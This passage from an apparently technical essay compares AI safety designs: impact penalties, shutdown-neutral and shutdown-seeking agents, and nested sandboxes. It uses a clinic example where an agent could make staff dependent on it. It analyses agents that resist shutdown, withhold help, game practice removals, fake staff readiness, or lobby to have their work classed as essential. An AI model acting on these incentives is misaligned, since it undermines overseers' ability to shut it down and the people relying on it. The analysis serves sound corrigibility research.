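One option, based on the stepwise inaction baseline, is to penalize the agent once for whatever an action adds to the removal gap, compared with doing nothing at that moment. In the earlier example, delivering a tool earned the agent 10 but brought a penalty of 2 for every remaining period, so the agent did best by delivering in the last period. With a single penalty of 2, it would score 8 whenever it delivered, and even a slight preference for earlier reward would make it deliver at once. Switching the tool off before an evaluation would not reverse the penalty.

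The result depends on how many future periods the charge covers. If designers add up the expected loss over all remaining periods, delivering the tool in period 1 incurs a single charge of 24, and the agent again does better by waiting. The agent can still avoid the charge by withholding the tool altogether or choosing a task that people need less.

Penalizing an effect only once also gives the agent no reason to repair it. Once the staff have forgotten how to manage appointments, the agent has already received the penalty. Retraining them would take time and would not reduce that penalty, just as closing the front door did not in Krakovna's example. Comparing with inaction from the start would avoid this problem, but at the clinic that means using W_never as the baseline again.

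This scheme works poorly for continuous services. Doing nothing for a month amounts to removing the agent for that month, so every month of ordinary service looks like an action that the clinic would miss. Lindner and colleagues note that the stepwise baseline is especially troublesome for continuous control, because at each moment it compares the agent's action with what would happen if the agent stopped controlling the system. Designers could replace inaction as the baseline with a fallback that experts know to be safe, such as an orderly return to the paper appointment book, but Lindner and colleagues warn that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible.

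### Paying for results as long as they last

Krakovna and colleagues propose continuing to reward an agent for as long as the finished state lasts. This would give the clinic's agent a reason not to let the scheduling system expire.

Lindner and colleagues object that a reward larger than the gap charge can lead the agent to accept other side effects. If the scheduling system brings a gap charge of 15 a month and the designers set the reward at 40 to be safe, the agent would accept up to 25 a month in charges for other damage. Lindner and colleagues also object that many tasks have no finished state. In scheduling, for example, new appointments arrive every day, and the agent earns its reward gradually.

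Their third objection, that continuing rewards give the agent a new motive to avoid shutdown, is the most serious here because the penalty is supposed to make shutdown easier. Designers can partly address it by counting results after the agent is shut down. During training, they could shut the agent down partway through an episode and still score it on how the scheduling system performed until the end. The agent would then receive the same reward for durable work whether or not it was running, and would have a reason to make its work durable. But this doesn't help with work that only the agent can do, because that work stops when the agent is shut down.

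### Different weights for different tasks

Designers can give the tasks people need most a lower penalty weight so that the agent doesn't avoid them. In the earlier example, the dosing agent earned 10 at either a city hospital with a gap of 5 or a village clinic with a gap of 45. With β at 0.5, the hospital scores 7.5. The clinic scores more only if its weight is below about 0.056.

At a weight that low, the agent has little reason to prepare anybody in the village for its removal, even though losing it would do the most harm there. Training a nurse would be worthwhile to the agent only if it narrowed the gap by about 18 points for every point of reward the agent gave up, compared with 2 points at the hospital.

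Raising the task reward works better. If dosing in the village earned more than 30, the agent would choose the village even with β at 0.5, and would still have the same reason to train the nurse. Either way, designers have to identify the tasks that matter, though impact penalties were meant to make that unnecessary. The agent would also gain by getting its preferred work classified as essential.

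### Practice removals

People can measure W_off by switching the agent off for a while and seeing how they manage. If they do this on dates the agent can't predict, it gains little by stopping work before an evaluation. These trials can also reveal a password that only the agent can renew, or a manual that nobody understands. But if the penalty still depends on the gap between how well people do with the agent and without it, the agent can still reduce the penalty by withholding help.

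Average performance during a practice removal can hide errors that people learned from the AI system. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe medical trainees who had received advice from a systematically biased AI system. When they later worked alone, they repeated its errors but were slightly more accurate on cases where the system had been right. A clinic that checked only the average might conclude that its staff had learned something useful and miss the repeated errors.

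A clinic also needs a comparison group, and it may learn little from one brief test. Even the fall in exam scores in the Turkish school trial is sensitive to the statistical correction for the small number of groups, according to Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues.

A harder problem is that the agent comes back after a practice removal. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that shuts down in one setting will also do so in a slightly different one. One of these conditions rules out "playing dead", where the agent enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. A practice removal is such a state by design. An agent that expects to return and be scored on how people managed without it has a reason to leave good notes. It would not have that reason before a permanent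 removal.

During the test, the clinic must also switch off any second program built on the same model, or the estimate of W_off will be too high. For urgent work, the clinic would need a simulation or a backup that is ready to take over.

### Requiring that shutdown do no harm

Designers can set a limit on removal cost instead of weighing it against the task. Carey and Everitt proposed an algorithm that searches for the policy with the highest reward among those that meet their three conditions of obedience, vigilance and caution. Caution requires people's expected welfare after shutdown to stay at or above a minimum.

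Suppose the clinic treats its welfare without an agent, 50, as neutral. Full service and half service both fail the test of caution, because they leave W_off at 35 and 42. Training the staff and idling both pass, and the agent chooses training because W_on is 76 with training and 50 with idling. The designers don't have to choose a β, and the agent can't meet the requirement by making itself less useful unless that also preserves people's skills.

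The formal model counts the agent as shut down only if its subagents have shut down too. The clinic's agent therefore couldn't meet the requirement by leaving a second program of its own running to set the doses.

The requirement still permits fragile work. A scheduling system that vanishes with the agent leaves the clinic at 50, which meets the requirement. The requirement can also exclude valuable work. If nothing could keep up the staff's skills, the agent would have to stay idle, and the clinic would lose a benefit of 30 to prevent a harm of 15. And because the requirement applies to expected welfare, it also permits a plan that leaves welfare at 60 nine times out of ten and at −40 the tenth time. Carey and Everitt assume that the measure of welfare already reflects people's aversion to risk.

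The main difficulty is obtaining that measure, as they acknowledge. Designers who had it could have the agent maximize it and would need shutdown much less. If they instead approximate caution with impact penalties, they must again choose a baseline, which brings back the problem of offsetting.

Designers also have to define shutdown. Cutting the power to a system that controls an electricity network may be dangerous, and the system may have passed its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt think that an agent should ideally end its influence on the world and return control responsibly. For the clinic, shutdown would then include a handover.

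### Agents with no reason to influence shutdown

An agent might make itself indispensable because it does better when people keep it running. Several designs eliminate that motive without penalizing the cost of removing the agent.

Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length. It may prefer a good ten-day run to a bad one, but has no preference between either and an eleven-day run. Cullen and colleagues' coin-collecting agents follow this idea. According to Thorstad, the researchers scored an agent's usefulness by comparing the coins it collected with the most it could have expected to collect in a run of that length, so a longer run brought no advantage in itself.

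*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) achieves something similar by changing the agent's reward for each action. The agent can refuse changes to its goal, including shutdown, without penalty. It predicts how well each action would serve its original goal if it refused. Whether or not it refuses, it receives that predicted value as an immediate reward, plus a small bonus if it accepts the changes. The agent optimizes only for immediate reward.

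Suppose that a task is worth 10, that unplugging the off-switch costs 1, and that the human is going to request shutdown. If the bonus is 0.1, the values are:

| What the agent does | Original goal | After the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the task and refuses shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Starts the task and accepts shutdown | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplugs the switch and would refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
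| Unplugs the switch and would accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now does best by starting the task and accepting shutdown. It has no reason to give up reward to unplug the switch, because its reward is already calculated as if it could have refused shutdown without losing any.

Hudson tested this in two gridworlds. In the first, an agent had to cross tiles that might shut it down, and it could disable them beforehand. It was meant to disable only the tiles that sent improper shutdown commands, not those that sent proper ones. It usually did so with the transformation and almost never under the other training methods. In the second world, the agent picked fruit and could receive a new goal. The transformation again came closest to the intended behaviour, but giving a large reward for accepting updates also worked well.

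Neither design stops people from becoming dependent. At the clinic, W_on is 80 for full service and 76 for training the staff, so an agent with no interest in survival still prefers full service, and the staff still forget how to do the work. Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't strictly discourage actions that prevent updates without lowering the agent's reward. The problem is worse here because the service that makes the agent indispensable also earns it a higher reward.

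Hudson also acknowledges that the transformation secures only obedience. Vigilance and harmless shutdown would have to come from the original goal, and if society depends heavily on AI systems, shutting them down could be worse than the harm they cause. Earlier methods had the same limitation. Carey and Everitt's guarantees for two designs that make an agent indifferent to shutdown requests assume that shutdown is harmless under every policy, or at least under the best one. Adding a gap penalty to the original goal wouldn't solve this problem, because the transformation would preserve the penalty's incentive to withhold help.

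Path-specific objectives stop an agent from earning reward in particular ways. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily say what they want it to be and an agent could easily do damage by manipulating it. They then score each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default action.

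In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. If the score always assumes that the person stays on the path, the agent gains nothing by pushing them and goes the long way. If the person falls in for another reason, the agent takes the short way.

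Farquhar and colleagues also simulated an article recommender, in which they marked users' preferences as delicate. This slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to harm it. One counterexample can show that something is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues think stability is hard to prove.

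The clinic staff's skills are not stable in this sense, since they fade through ordinary use of the agent. Marking them as delicate would even be counterproductive, because the score would ignore any improvement the agent made to them, so the agent would lose 4 points by training staff and earn nothing. If designers added a gap penalty, the agent could no longer lower the penalty by teaching, but could still lower it by reducing W_on.

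Designers could instead hold W_on fixed in the penalty while letting it vary in the task reward. The agent could then lower the penalty only by raising W_off, which is equivalent to rewarding W_off directly.

### Agents that seek shutdown

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers giving an agent the primary goal of being off. Martin, Everitt and Hutter, and later Goldstein and Robinson, had discussed versions of the idea. Gunter and colleagues point out that an agent that could easily switch itself off would be of little use, so Conitzer's design makes shutdown difficult and gives the agent a secondary goal of being helpful if it fails to shut down.

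The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. The inner one is just strong enough to hold an agent whose abilities don't worry its designers. A simple off-button sits outside the inner sandbox, and a second sandbox, made as strong as possible, surrounds both. Each dangerous ability should give the agent an easy way to reach the button. For example, a visit to a certain public website could open the inner sandbox, so an agent that gained unrestricted access to the web could reach the button and shut down at once.

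Such an agent has no motive to become indispensable. The safeguard also does not require people to give up something they need, because the agent itself presses the button. Conitzer recognizes that people may be tempted to keep using an AI system for its benefits when they should shut it down.

Conitzer describes a danger that the same feature creates. Suppose a very powerful agent has not found its way out, and it helps with so many things that people become extremely, perhaps existentially, dependent on it. If it then manages to shut itself down, people might be able to return to an earlier, slightly less capable system. But if a widely publicized discovery made the shutdown possible, the earlier system might be able to use it too. Conitzer suggests that, where possible, the ways out should be puzzles that an agent either solves immediately or never solves. This would make a late shutdown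 less likely, but he does not claim that designers can always arrange it.

A shutdown-seeking agent therefore makes preparation more valuable. At the clinic, training the staff gives higher expected welfare than full service once the chance of losing the agent exceeds 4/19, or about 21 percent. Such an agent may raise that chance considerably, and its designers may not know by how much.

Conitzer also considers promising the agent that people will shut it down if it does a reasonable job. Designers could define that job as successfully handing over its work to the staff, so that the agent would want them to become independent. But the agent might try to make the staff look ready before they were, and people who still depended on it would be tempted to break the promise.

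### Ranking objectives and adjusting the weight

Designers can also rank the task below safety objectives instead of trading it against a penalty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five separate objectives: deferring to people, preserving access to the off-switch, telling the truth, having little impact and, last, doing the task. Their weights are so far apart that success at a lower objective can't make up for failure at a higher one.

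If designers placed removal cost above the task in such a ranking, the choice of measure would matter even more than it does in a weighted sum. With the removal gap, the clinic's agent would stay idle, because only idling brings the gap to zero. With lasting harm, training and idling would tie at zero, and the agent would choose training because it does better on the task. But the agent would refuse work that did any harm, however great the benefit, whenever it had a harmless alternative.

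Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the weighted sum but adjust the weight while the agent is operating. Several weaker AI models, the overseers, score each action the agent might take. The penalty adds up how far those scores differ, in either direction, from the scores for a safe default action. After each step, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

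new weight = old weight + step size × (loss − target)

Suppose the clinic applied this to lasting harm with one check a month, counting a harmful month as 1 and a harmless one as 0. With a target of 0.05 and a step size of 0.1, a harmful month would raise the weight by 0.095 and a harmless one would lower it by 0.005, so 19 harmless months would cancel the increase from one harmful month. The designers wouldn't need to know the right weight in advance.

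Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss approaches the target or falls below it, even if circumstances change in the worst possible way. They tested the method in text-based adventure games with moral choices. In one game, targets of 5, 10 and 15 percent led to violation rates of 6.2, 10.9 and 12.7 percent, compared with 21.5 percent without the penalty. With the 15 percent target, the agent earned about as much reward as without the penalty.

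The clinic would get slower results. If the weight started at 0 and the agent was sure to behave safely at a weight of 1, the guarantee after 100 monthly checks, or more than eight years, would allow harm in up to 16 percent of months. The method may do better than its guarantee. Overman and Bayati also say it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run average.

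The proof assumes that the default action is harmless. Idling isn't harmless at a clinic whose staff have forgotten their work, so raising the weight could increase the harm. The games had no do-nothing action, so Overman and Bayati used whichever action broke the fewest rules as the default. The clinic could similarly use service combined with staff training. It would also have to define the loss as lasting harm, because counting the removal gap as loss would raise the weight whenever the agent was useful.

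### How the designs compare

The table shows whether each design removes the gain from the four unwanted responses. "Mostly" means the gain remains only in special cases, such as a short refresher course before a known evaluation date. The designs that deal only with shutdown don't penalize removal cost, so their rows assume an added penalty on the gap. The last two rows assume a penalty on lasting harm.

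| Design | Withholding or delaying benefits | Fragile work | Undoing value before an evaluation | Avoiding needed tasks | Main problem left or created |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge lasting harm | Mostly | No | Mostly | Partly | Depends on an estimate of W_never |
| Reward W_off | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Credits changes the agent didn't cause |
| Charge each action once | Delay only | Partly | Yes | No | No reason to repair past harm |
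| Pay while results last | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | New motive to avoid shutdown |
| Lower the weight for needed tasks | No | No | No | Yes | Least preparation where loss hurts most |
| Practice removals on random dates | No | Partly | Yes | No | Can harm people during the test |
| Require harmless shutdown | Mostly | No | Mostly | Partly | Needs a full measure of welfare |
| Thornley's neutral agents | No | No | No | No | Dependence grows as a side effect |
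| Hudson's transformation | No | No | No | No | Preserves faults in the original goal |
| Path-specific objective with skills marked as delicate | No | No | No | No | No reason to train people |
| Shutdown-seeking agent | No | No | No | No | People may lose it without warning |
| Rank harm above the task | Mostly | No | Mostly | No | Refuses work that does slight harm |
| Adjust the weight during operation | Mostly | No | Mostly | Partly | Slow to adjust and needs a safe default |
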